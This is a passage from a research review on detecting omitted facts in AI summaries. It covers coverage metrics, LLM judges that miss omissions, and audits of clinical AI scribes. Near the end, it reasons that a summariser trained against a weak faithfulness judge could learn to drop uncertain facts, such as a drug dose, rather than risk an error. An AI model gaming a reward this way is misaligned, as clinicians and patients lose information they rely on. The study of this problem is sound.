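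Suppose the model rated the diagnosis, the allergy, the doxycycline prescription and the ramipril instruction 5 on both scales, and the other four facts 3 on both. The first four facts then have an importance of 2 each and the other four have 1 each, for a total of 12. Leaving out the allergy lowers the score to 83%, while leaving out the blood test lowers it to 92%. Unweighted coverage is 87.5% in both cases.

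Jafari and colleagues used this measure on closed-book answers and found that models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full set. If the same is true of summaries, unweighted coverage will make omissions look more serious than they are. But these weights are only a model's estimates of importance. The Pyramid weights are based on what people chose to include in their summaries, so they can understate the importance of a rare but dangerous detail that may appear in few of them. Neither kind of weight directly measures the harm an omission would cause.

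### Finding omitted lines in a conversation

Before language models could match facts reliably, researchers looked for omissions by comparing words. Zou and colleagues built a dataset, OLDS, that marks the utterances in a conversation that a summary has missed. Their program selects the utterances whose words best match the human summary, then does the same for the machine's summary. It marks an utterance as omitted if it selected that utterance only for the human summary. It also marks an utterance selected for both if the utterance shares a word with the human summary that the machine's summary lacks. If several utterances have the same missing words, the program marks only the earliest.

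In the conversation about May's depression, the program marks two lines as omitted: Adam saying he worries about her, and Karen saying she has a friend who is a psychologist. Human annotators accepted 95% of the label sets they checked. However, the program doesn't match synonyms, so it could mark Karen's line as omitted even if the summary called her friend a therapist.

By this measure, at least 70% of the summaries by pre-trained models of the time had an omission. For longer meetings and customer-service conversations, the figure was close to 90%. Zou and colleagues also trained models to find the omitted utterances without seeing the human summary. On messenger conversations, the best model found 48% of the omitted utterances, and 47% of the utterances it flagged were real omissions. Omissions were hardest to detect in the best summarisers' output, presumably because those that remained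 were less obvious.

### Asking a model what is missing

*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) presents three methods for measuring omission without human summaries, though in source-grounded question answering rather than summarisation. Each method lists the relevant facts that an answer covers and those it misses. The score is the number covered divided by the total.

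- The **end-to-end method** gives a language model the question, the sources and the answer in a single prompt and asks for both lists.
- The **entailment method** splits the sources and the answer into short statements and discards irrelevant ones from the sources. A model then compares the statements in pairs. A source statement counts as covered if something in the answer implies it.
- The **question-and-answer method** has a model write questions about the contents of the texts. The model answers each question once from the sources and once from the answer under test, then compares the results.

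For Ms Hale's visit, the last method might use the question "Which drugs is she allergic to?" The answer in her record is penicillin, but the summary that omits her allergy contains no answer, so the allergy goes on the list of missing facts. The entailment method would need 184 comparisons for eight claims and eight relevant source facts, because it compares each claim with each fact, and each fact with every other fact, in both directions.

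To test the methods, Dejl and colleagues used two collections in which the sources contradict each other. They knew whether each answer reflected one side of the conflict or both, so they could check whether the scores were consistent with that. The end-to-end method did best, with 85% consistent scores when it used Llama 4. The question-and-answer method reached 81% and depended less on the choice of model. Human annotators also checked 50 examples, using the best version of each method:

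| Method | Examples with no errors in either list |
|---|---|
| End-to-end | 88% |
| Question and answer | 66% |
| Entailment | 48% |

The simplest method did best, probably because the entailment method compares statements without their context. But an answer that ignores one side of a conflict has a large and fairly obvious gap, so this result is weak evidence that one prompt can find a single missing condition in a long document. On longer sources, the researchers found that the end-to-end method sometimes failed to match statements with the same meaning but different wording. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives an example from clinical notes in which an overall judge passed every version of a note, but checking each fact separately revealed that one was missing.

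A coverage score means little without the method that produced it, because different methods can score the same answers differently. One model's answers to 500 questions from an internet forum scored 0.83 with the end-to-end method and 0.71 with the question-and-answer method, which divides the sources into more facts.

### When a program can list every fact

In some fields a program can derive the facts from structured data, so nobody has to choose them. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses timing data from 157 Formula One races. Models received part of the data and had to explain a decision, such as when a driver changed tyres. Although this is not document summarisation, it also requires conveying what matters without adding anything. For a tyre strategy, the program lists the number of stops, the lap of each stop, the tyres fitted and the finishing position. A language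 model extracts the claims from each explanation, and the program checks them against the data.

The scores are

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims made

recall = key facts conveyed ÷ all key facts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall, and lies closer to the lower of the two. A summary of Ms Hale's visit that gave only the diagnosis would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.125. Their simple average is 0.56, but their F1 is 0.22. The no-allergy summary has an F1 of 0.93, and the X-ray summary has an F1 of 0.94.

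Santillana compared six models in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The contrast was greatest in Portuguese:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Rank by precision | Rank by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 3= | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 3= | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5 | 4 |
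| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 6 | 1 |

A developer who looked only at precision would choose Grok and reject Claude, although Claude conveyed nearly twice as many of the facts and was only seven points less precise. In English, however, Claude and Grok had both the highest precision and the highest F1, so high precision did not always come from saying little. The two rankings still differed in English, with DeepSeek last by precision and third by F1. In a second test, on weather forecasts, the most precise model was again never the most complete.

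The low recall might simply mean that nobody had asked for every fact. Santillana therefore gave five of the models a second English prompt that did ask for them. Average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47:

| Model | Recall, neutral prompt | Recall, prompt asking for every fact |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.56 |
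| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.42 | 0.52 |

Most of the fall comes from Grok. Without Grok, the average would have fallen from 0.55 to 0.52. The result is good evidence that such a prompt doesn't reliably raise coverage, but weak evidence that it generally lowers it. Grok's drop is also large enough that it may reflect a scoring fault. Santillana reports that failed calls to the claim extractor were earlier counted as zeros, which reversed a ranking until the affected answers were rescored.

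The program's list of facts is complete only for the types of fact it derives. One model named a driver whom the data had not identified and credited him with a gain in the title race. Its explanation still had perfect precision because the extractor had no category for such claims. An explanation could likewise omit an important fact outside the program's categories without lowering its recall.

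### Changing a fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) looks for omissions by editing the source. A language model given the source can assign a probability to each token of any summary. Changing a fact in the source should make the summary less likely if the summary conveys that fact, but should have little effect on the summary's probability if the fact was omitted.

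For a summary S with T tokens and a source X, the average log-probability is

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × sum of log p(each token | X and the tokens before it).

If X′ is the source with one fact changed, the drop is

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′).

A small drop suggests an omission. The researchers average Δ over up to three replacements for the same fact, so the result depends less on any one replacement.

For Ms Hale's visit, the evaluator could change "penicillin" to "aspirin" in the record. The good summary still says that she is allergic to penicillin, which now contradicts its source. If the probability of "penicillin" falls from 0.9 to 0.01 and the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, Δ for a 90-token summary is log(0.9 ÷ 0.01) ÷ 90, or 0.05. For the summary that omits the allergy, Δ should be close to zero. Because the formula divides by length, the same fact produces a smaller Δ in a longer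 summary.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. Each pair consisted of a human summary and a version with one fact removed or made vague. In one case, "nearly three quarters" of primary schools became "a large share". They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen summary with an omission receives a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without. Scoring at random would give an AUROC of 0.5.

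| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| COVERAGE-TRACE, four models | 0.764–0.825 |
| Best method that reads only the summary and the fact | 0.640 |
| Share of the fact's words found in the summary | 0.609 |
| COVERAGE-TRACE with one replacement, taken from the wrong example | 0.533–0.553 |
| COVERAGE-TRACE with one replacement, adjusted for paraphrase | 0.591–0.624 |

Replacements taken from other examples brought the score close to chance, so the method responds to the particular fact. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing a single detail, so an evaluator would not need to invent plausible alternatives.

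The last row shows a serious weakness. The researchers also reworded the fact in the source without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of this rewording from the effect of changing the fact. The AUROC then fell to about 0.6, below that of the best simpler method. In one example, replacing "simple" with "complex" in the source correctly separated the two summaries, but replacing it with "straightforward" reversed their order. Much of the signal therefore comes from words that the summary and source share, so a summary that paraphrases a fact might appear to omit it.

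The method also needs someone to name the fact beforehand, so it can only check whether a summary conveys that fact. The tests were small, and 12 of the 80 pairs were poorly constructed, although excluding them changed the results little. With a single replacement, the method was best at detecting missing quantities (0.888) and worse at detecting missing reasons for decisions (0.719).

### Why length and copying are poor substitutes

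Length is easy to measure, and a developer can take a sharp fall as a warning that something is wrong, but length doesn't show what was left out. Removing the allergy from the good summary of Ms Hale's visit shortens it from 69 words to 64. If the model replaced the allergy with "She talked about her daughter's wedding", the summary would have 70 words. Its extractive overlap would not fall either, so neither measure would reveal the omission.

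Longer texts don't reliably contain more of the right facts. Jafari and colleagues measured how many claims closed-book answers made per fact on a reference list. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 7B both made just over five per fact, but GPT-4o mini covered 42.6% of the facts and Qwen covered 34.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made eight per fact but covered only 44.4%.

Counting supported claims is a slightly better shortcut. One version treats recall as complete once a text has K supported claims, and some developers train on the resulting score, F1@K. But, as Dejl and colleagues point out, such a count doesn't identify the missing facts. A summary could leave out the allergy, the doxycycline and the ramipril and reach the same count with three true remarks about the roadworks.

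| Measure | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid | At least five human summaries and hand annotation | Loss of facts that most people include | Brevity, unless every score uses the same total weight |
| Key-fact matching | A list of key facts and a model to match them | Any listed fact that is missing | Facts and conditions that the list lacks |
| OLDS labels | A conversation and a human summary | Utterances with missing words | Anything the human summary lacks; it also mistakes synonyms for omissions |
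| End-to-end prompt | The sources and a capable model | Large gaps, such as one side of a dispute | Some matches in long sources |
| Question and answer | The sources and many model calls | Missing facts, even when the wording differs | Facts that no question asks about |
| Facts from structured data | Data from which a program can derive the facts | Every missing fact of the types it covers | Facts of any other type |
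| COVERAGE-TRACE | A named fact and access to token probabilities | Missing quantities in particular | Facts that nobody named; it also confuses wording with meaning |
| Length | The summary alone | Severe shortening | Key facts replaced by trivial ones |
| Extractive overlap | The source and the summary | Heavy copying | Whether the copied words convey a key fact |

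## Tests of whether AI judges notice omissions

A developer without a list of key facts can give an LLM judge the source and the summary and ask whether the summary omits anything important. Researchers test how well this works by removing known information from a text and checking whether the model detects the omission.

### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and sets of changes to computer code. A simple program could solve the task by comparing the two versions line by line. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged an F1 of only 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on code.

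The researchers also tested three of the models on insertions by adding lines from a Harry Potter dataset instead of deleting anything. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. With deletions, the same models had scored between 30% and 74% on poems and between 29% and 36% on code. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem even to a reader who never looks at the original.

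Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss omissions because of how attention works. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on the most relevant parts of its input, and a deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, they marked each gap with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2% to 62.1%. The result fits their explanation but does not prove it, since a marker showing where to look would help whatever the cause.

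The top score on the website for AbsenceBench, the benchmark from *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, is still the 71.2% from 2025, so these figures may understate what late-2026 models can do. Judging a summary also differs from the benchmark's task, because the judge has to work out which omissions matter and can't do that by matching lines.

### Clinical notes with one known error

Fox, Markham and colleagues at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools, studied this harder task in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one clean note and one that has a single known error. Each pair is based on the transcript of a consultation with an actor, a simulated patient or an invented one.

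They could not simply use clinicians' own notes as the clean versions. When they had models compare 98 such notes with their transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages for the two collections were about 7 and 11 per note. No clinician confirmed these counts, so the true figures may be lower. The researchers therefore worked from the transcripts:

1. A model listed the facts that a transcript established, with a supporting quotation for each, without seeing any note. Three further checks looked for unsupported facts, for trivia or important gaps, and for information that could not have come from the transcript.
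2. Models repaired the existing note until it agreed with the list. This became the clean note.
3. Two models from different families graded how much the loss of each fact would matter, as critical, supporting or peripheral. Where they disagreed, the researchers used the lower grade.
4. Models mapped every place where the note stated a fact. The researchers then removed the fact completely or left a trace of it elsewhere in the note.
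5. A panel of models checked that the fact was absent as intended and that the note still read naturally. The researchers discarded any pair that failed.

In the first step, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the writers of invented consultations had recorded. Removing facts was harder because clinical notes repeat information. About a third of the facts appeared more than once, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the panel's check.

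The main tests used 495 pairs and 112 clean notes. In 293 pairs the flawed note had an omission, and in the other 202 it had an added or altered statement.

### Eight ways to ask a judge

One of the two ways Fox and colleagues scored judges was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed note a lower score than the clean one. Ties count as half, so a judge that gave 9 out of 10 to both the good summary of Ms Hale's visit and the one without her allergy would get half credit for that pair. A judge that guessed would get 0.5 overall.

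In normal use, a judge has no clean note for comparison, so the researchers also measured how often judges flagged a note presented without one. This figure means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean notes that the judge flags.

The eight designs tested all used the same GPT model, without reasoning. The judge checked either faithfulness alone or both faithfulness and completeness. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note once, or eight times with the results averaged.

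| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired: added or altered | Paired: omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
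| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design detected added or altered statements well, with paired scores from 0.79 to 0.94, but detected omissions poorly, with scores from 0.50 to 0.63. The first four rows are weak evidence of a defect, because a judge of faithfulness alone need not penalise omissions. The last four rows are a better test, because the researchers told the judge to look for missing information. It still ranked the pairs only slightly better than chance. The yes/no versions flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged about a third of the clean ones.

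The added and altered statements were constructed in an earlier round than most of the omissions, which could have affected the comparison. However, the gap widened slightly when the researchers used only the newer omissions.

The choice of model made a difference. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the single-score design that checked both qualities reached 0.683 on omissions and 0.961 on added or altered statements. It flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and 2.1% of the clean ones, so a stronger judge can detect some omissions when asked one plain question. Part of the improvement may come from reasoning, which the researchers could not switch off completely for Gemini.

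### The same weakness in other tasks

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on chatbot answers to patients' medical questions. These answers are not summaries and have no source to be checked against, so spotting an omission requires knowledge of what a safe answer would include. Three models judged the answers using a three-point rating, a five-point scale based on possible harm, or a checklist for each question.

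Across the valid comparisons, the judges' AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. For one of the two datasets, GPT-4.1 labelled the answers for completeness using criteria that clinicians wrote. Clinicians labelled the other dataset directly, and no judge scored above 0.56 on it.

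Even when an AI judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. A developer who checked only the verdicts would have counted the other cases as successes too. In one of them, the clinician flagged the lack of a warning about weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the judge flagged the lack of warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

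In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when models reviewed lists of correct answers. They gave the models lists of words with a particular meaning, after adding two wrong words or removing two right ones. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86% of the wrong words but restored only 15% of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter version restored 37.5%, but proposed more than five unwarranted additions to each complete list.

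Chen and colleagues then gave GPT-5.1 an easier task, showing it all 15 candidate words and a simple rule for which belonged, such as "contains a double letter". It restored missing words 64% of the time, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the complete lists. They point out that a reviewer can check a wrong entry by looking at it, but has to think of a missing entry before checking it. A judge of summaries has an advantage here, because the source contains every fact that could be missing.

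### Changes that made little difference

Fox and colleagues tried to improve their judges without changing the basic task. Telling a judge to check completeness as well as faithfulness raised its paired score on omissions by 0.04 to 0.08 but also caused more false alarms. Asking the judge eight times instead of once added 0.01 to 0.05.

They also edited the prompt of a faithfulness judge used at their company. The prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors", and deleting it did not help. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection to 25.6%, from 13.1% with neither instruction, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. This wording change helped most, but the paired score was still only 0.556.

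Automatic prompt optimisation did no better. The researchers used GEPA, a method in which a language model reads explanations of a prompt's mistakes, rewrites the prompt and keeps versions that score higher. In the main test, they optimised one prompt for an overall judge and another for checking facts individually. On consultations not used in the optimisation, the paired scores changed by +0.004 and −0.023, both small enough to be noise.

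DeLucia and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added worked examples and instructions to search for gaps. On one dataset, Llama 3.3 70B's detection of incomplete answers rose from 27% to 68%, but its AUROC barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.64. The model had become more likely to call any answer incomplete, but no better at distinguishing incomplete answers from complete ones.

### Checking one fact at a time

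Omission detection improved when Fox and colleagues replaced the open question with a series of specific ones. Their pipeline works much like the key-fact measures of the previous section, but it draws its facts from the transcript:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 on average.
2. A second model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
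3. The judge decides whether the note conveys each fact fully, partly or not at all.
4. A program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For Ms Hale's visit, the judge would check whether the summary conveys her penicillin allergy. A "no" would be enough to flag the summary, so the judge would no longer have to notice unprompted that something was missing.

The second method came from an early GEPA run. The winning prompt tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one, all in a single call. Without reasoning, the method flagged 23.0% of the notes with omissions and 21.9% of the clean ones, so it was useless. It worked once the researchers let the model reason. They flagged a note if the judge scored it below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

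| Method | Paired: added or altered | Paired: omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Evolved prompt with reasoning | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The pipeline names the missing fact, so a clinician knows what to look for, but it costs about $0.45 per note. The evolved prompt costs about a tenth as much and found 58.9% of the critical omissions, compared with the pipeline's 39.7%, but it returns only a score. The pipeline is poor at detecting added or altered statements, because adding an invented X-ray, for example, does not remove any real fact. A developer who used the pipeline would still need a separate check for faithfulness.

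The rule for turning verdicts on individual facts into a decision to flag a note matters as much as the verdicts themselves. Average coverage across all facts was similar for clean notes (95.3%) and notes with an omission (92.9%), because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. On held-out data, flagging notes by average coverage detected 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. With the same verdicts, flagging any missing critical fact detected 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

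Another experiment separated the effect of having a list from the effect of checking each item. When an overall judge received the pipeline's list but still gave a single score, its paired result rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Separate verdicts on a similar list raised the result to 0.786. Reasoning also helped, but an overall judge with both the list and reasoning reached only 0.699.

One objection is that the pipeline resembles how the benchmark was built and uses the same model to extract facts. Two results partly answer this. A simpler fact-by-fact method, with different prompts and a different extraction model, also scored about 0.8. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best overall judge disagreed, and agreed with the pipeline every time without knowing which had given which verdict. But that physician was one of the paper's authors, and no independent clinician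 has confirmed that the removed facts belonged in the notes.

The false-alarm rates did not carry over to real products either. Both methods were tested on notes by commercial AI scribes, including 174 in which an earlier audit had found no errors. The pipeline flagged 22.4% of those 174, and the evolved prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of these flags may be correct, since the audit could have missed omissions. With a new threshold chosen on the same notes, the evolved prompt detected 32.2% of the notes with known omissions and flagged 5.2% of the others. A hospital would therefore need to set the threshold using its own notes.

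### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods failed when a note was missing its main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the evolved prompt flagged four. Suppose Ms Hale's note had no entry under "Allergies", but its plan said "doxycycline, as she is allergic to penicillin". A judge that checks whether the note conveys the allergy would correctly answer yes.

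Such a note has no omission under the definition of coverage used here, because it still conveys the key fact. Excluding these 57 notes raises the detection rates to 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the evolved prompt. The missing entry could still cause harm, because in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full benchmark, the surviving statement was under a different heading, where a doctor reading only the allergy list would not see it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section, but they have not tested this.

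### Human reviewers

People also miss omissions, but perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. According to Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing the messages caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors. If this holds for clinical notes, the large gap in detection between omissions and other errors is specific to AI judges.

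The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because the physicians and the AI judges did different tasks. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to identify. Detection rates also vary widely with the task. Fox and colleagues cite a test of CARE, a system that flags possible errors in medical summaries, in which clinicians with the source beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words in radiology reports, where the surrounding text often reveals the gap. None of these figures shows that people would do better than the best AI methods on the same notes.

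### Using a judge as a training reward

A judge cannot penalise an omission it misses, so adding "is the summary complete?" to a faithfulness reward may do little to prevent omissions. This is an inference, since none of these studies trained a summariser on such a judge. Paired discrimination is the best guide to the size of the effect, because GRPO compares summaries of the same source and DPO learns from pairs of them.

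The judge that checked both qualities and gave one score rated the complete note higher in 27% of the omission pairs, the incomplete note higher in about 10%, and the two equally in 63%. That is a lead of 17 percentage points for the complete note, compared with a lead of 79 points for the clean note when the error was an added or altered statement. This judge would penalise a wrong dose of Ms Hale's doxycycline far more reliably than a missing one, so a model unsure of the dose would often be safer leaving it out.

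The signal is weak, but a small advantage can add up over thousands of summaries during training. Each of these notes also lacked only one fact. A judge would probably notice if a summary lost half its content, so an overall completeness reward might prevent severe shortening while still letting the model omit single facts.

Judging each key fact separately should give a stronger signal than an overall rating. That would fit the DPO experiments of Song and colleagues, in which preference pairs based on key-fact scores raised coverage but pairs based on overall ratings did not, although the two sets of pairs also differed in other ways.

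An incomplete list makes a flawed reward. When Chen and colleagues used model-written answer keys as a reward, accuracy fell by 1.9 points on a task where the keys were nearly complete. It fell by 18.5 points on a vocabulary task where the keys were much less complete, although the dictionary they used to measure accuracy was itself incomplete. In summarisation, a reward based on an incomplete list would not penalise a model for omitting facts missing from that list.

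## Audits of summarisers in use

Doctors use AI to draft clinical notes, and many people ask chatbots to summarise research. Researchers have audited such tools by comparing their output with the sources. These audits give good evidence of how often the tools omit important information, but weaker evidence of why, because the auditors had no control over the tools' training.

### A census of AI scribes

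An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the doctor to check and sign. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations were simulated or scripted, so none involved a real patient. The search for errors had three stages:

1. Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times. Eleven readings each looked for one type of error, and the twelfth looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 possible errors.
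2. The same model set aside those it considered unimportant, leaving 5,898.
3. Two models from different companies tried to refute each remaining error, and a third settled disagreements. Only 618 survived.

At least one of these errors appeared in 177 notes (31.3%). The rate falls to 24.8% if invented names, sexes and dates are excluded. A patient's record might have prevented some of those. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors and affected 15.4% of the notes. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. In one case, the patient had answered a question about allergies, but the note recorded a new prescription without the patient's allergy status.

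In another group of 53 findings, all from one scribe, the note left out a diagnosis that the doctor had stated. For example, a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. The omissions occurred in both of the product's note templates. Fox and colleagues think the product's note format is responsible. But faithfulness training could have the same effect, because a verifier might reject a firm diagnosis based on a tentative remark. The notes alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

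One of the paper's authors, a physician, confirmed 20 of the 21 proposed errors they checked, and an independent clinician confirmed all 12. However, the clinicians also confirmed all 13 of the proposed errors they saw that the models had rejected. Either the models were too strict, or clinicians tend to agree with any error they are shown.

### Human audits of clinical notes

In audits of similar tools, most errors were omissions. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro (2025) had medical residents read scripts of real consultations aloud with a researcher while one of two commercial AI scribes listened. The residents then checked the notes for errors.

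*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five digital scribes on recordings of 14 simulated consultations and graded each note against a checklist of key facts. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) also used 14 simulated consultations and a checklist, but gave ChatGPT-4 professional transcripts and a one-line prompt.

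| Audit | Notes | How reviewers found errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro, product A | 22 | Residents who had read the script | 83% |
| Biro, product B | 22 | Residents who had read the script | 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70 | Checklist of key facts | 76.3% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 42 | Checklist of key facts | 86.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 | AI search followed by AI refutation | 23.1% |

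*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial scribes on eight British scenarios and also found that omissions were the most common type of error.

Anderson and colleagues judged that 13 errors could cause severe harm or death, and nine of these involved omissions. Two of the five scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

If faithfulness training makes models include less, the products that invent the least may also omit the most. Biro's results fit this loosely. Product A made 55 omissions and 3 additions, while product B made 33 omissions and 7 additions. But the additions are too few to support a conclusion. The products differed more in irrelevant or misplaced text than in additions, with 4 cases for A and 15 for B, so product A may simply write more selective notes.

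The five products that Anderson and colleagues tested do not fit the prediction:

| Product | Words per note | Key facts omitted | Commission errors, per 100 key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 446 | 13.3% | 1.9 |
| B | 491 | 17.9% | 1.9 |
| C | 516 | 17.3% | 0.9 |
| D | 495 | 18.7% | 1.8 |
| E | 271 | 34.1% | 6.9 |

A commission error is an incorrect statement in the note. Product E, the only free one, made the most omission and commission errors, and the other four products differed little. This is weak evidence against a trade-off between the two kinds of error, because a poor model can be worse at everything. Faithfulness training could still have increased omissions within any one product.

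### How counting rules change the rates

The share of errors that are omissions is a poor measure of whether faithfulness training causes omission. Suppose an AI scribe writes ten notes, each of which should contain eight key facts. One note omits Ms Hale's penicillin allergy and her blood test, and another invents an X-ray. Omissions make up 67% of the errors, affect 10% of the notes and remove 2.5% of the key facts. If the developer trained the model to stop inventing X-rays and nothing else changed, omissions would rise to 100% of the errors, even though the model omitted no more facts than before.

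The census looks less unusual when compared with a study that also counts by note. Fox and colleagues compare their figure of 15.4% of notes with a pilot in which physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%.

The number of errors counted also depends on how reviewers define an error. In the census, the refuting models upheld 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions, which are harder to settle from the transcript alone. One of the two refuting models later re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions and classified ten as rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A reviewer who checked each section separately would have counted some of these.

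Fox and colleagues tested how the strictness of the instructions affected Claude Opus 5's judgements of 1,295 possible errors from 115 notes. The model upheld 9.3% when told to refute any it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

Strictness had less effect on the mix of errors. Omissions made up 22.3% to 33.9% of the upheld errors, depending on the reviewing model and its instructions. Even the highest figure is well below the human audits' 54%, so strictness alone probably doesn't explain the gap. How reviewers search may matter more, since a checklist draws attention to every missing fact but is less suited to finding invented ones. The products also differed.

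Even within one study, hallucination and omission rates can have different denominators. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked 450 notes from experiments with GPT-4. They marked 1.47% of the notes' sentences as hallucinations and 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences as omitted. The omission rate is a little over twice the hallucination rate, but transcripts are much longer than notes, so there were about nine times as many omitted sentences as hallucinated ones (3.8 and 0.4 per note).

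The doctors classified 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. But omissions were so much more common that there were more than three major omissions for every major hallucination.

### The same model with different prompts

Asgari and colleagues, who were developing a note-writing product, also showed how much omission can change without retraining. They varied the prompt but kept the same version of GPT-4, and used 25 consultations in each experiment.

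One series began with a prompt for a structured record of the patient's problems. Later versions added rules, such as always stating whether the patient has drug allergies, preserving quantities and including important negative findings. Major omissions fell from 61 to 0 and minor ones from 130 to 54. There were four hallucinations before the changes and three after.

In another series, similar rules reduced major omissions from 24 to 10. An ordinary structured prompt produced 24 major omissions and 4 major hallucinations, but having the model extract a list of facts and then write the note from it produced 47 and 25. Listing facts first made this model's notes worse, although it had helped the AI judges in the previous section.

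The researchers refined their prompts on the same small set of consultations, so the improvements might be smaller on new ones. Even so, two products that use the same model could have very different omission rates because of their prompts, which outside auditors rarely see.

### Qualifiers missing from research summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee compared a plain request for a summary with two longer prompts, one telling the model to work step by step and the other telling it not to introduce inaccuracies. They found that asking for accuracy made broad scientific conclusions more common. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts in this test had broad conclusions to begin with.

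| Model | Broad conclusions: plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

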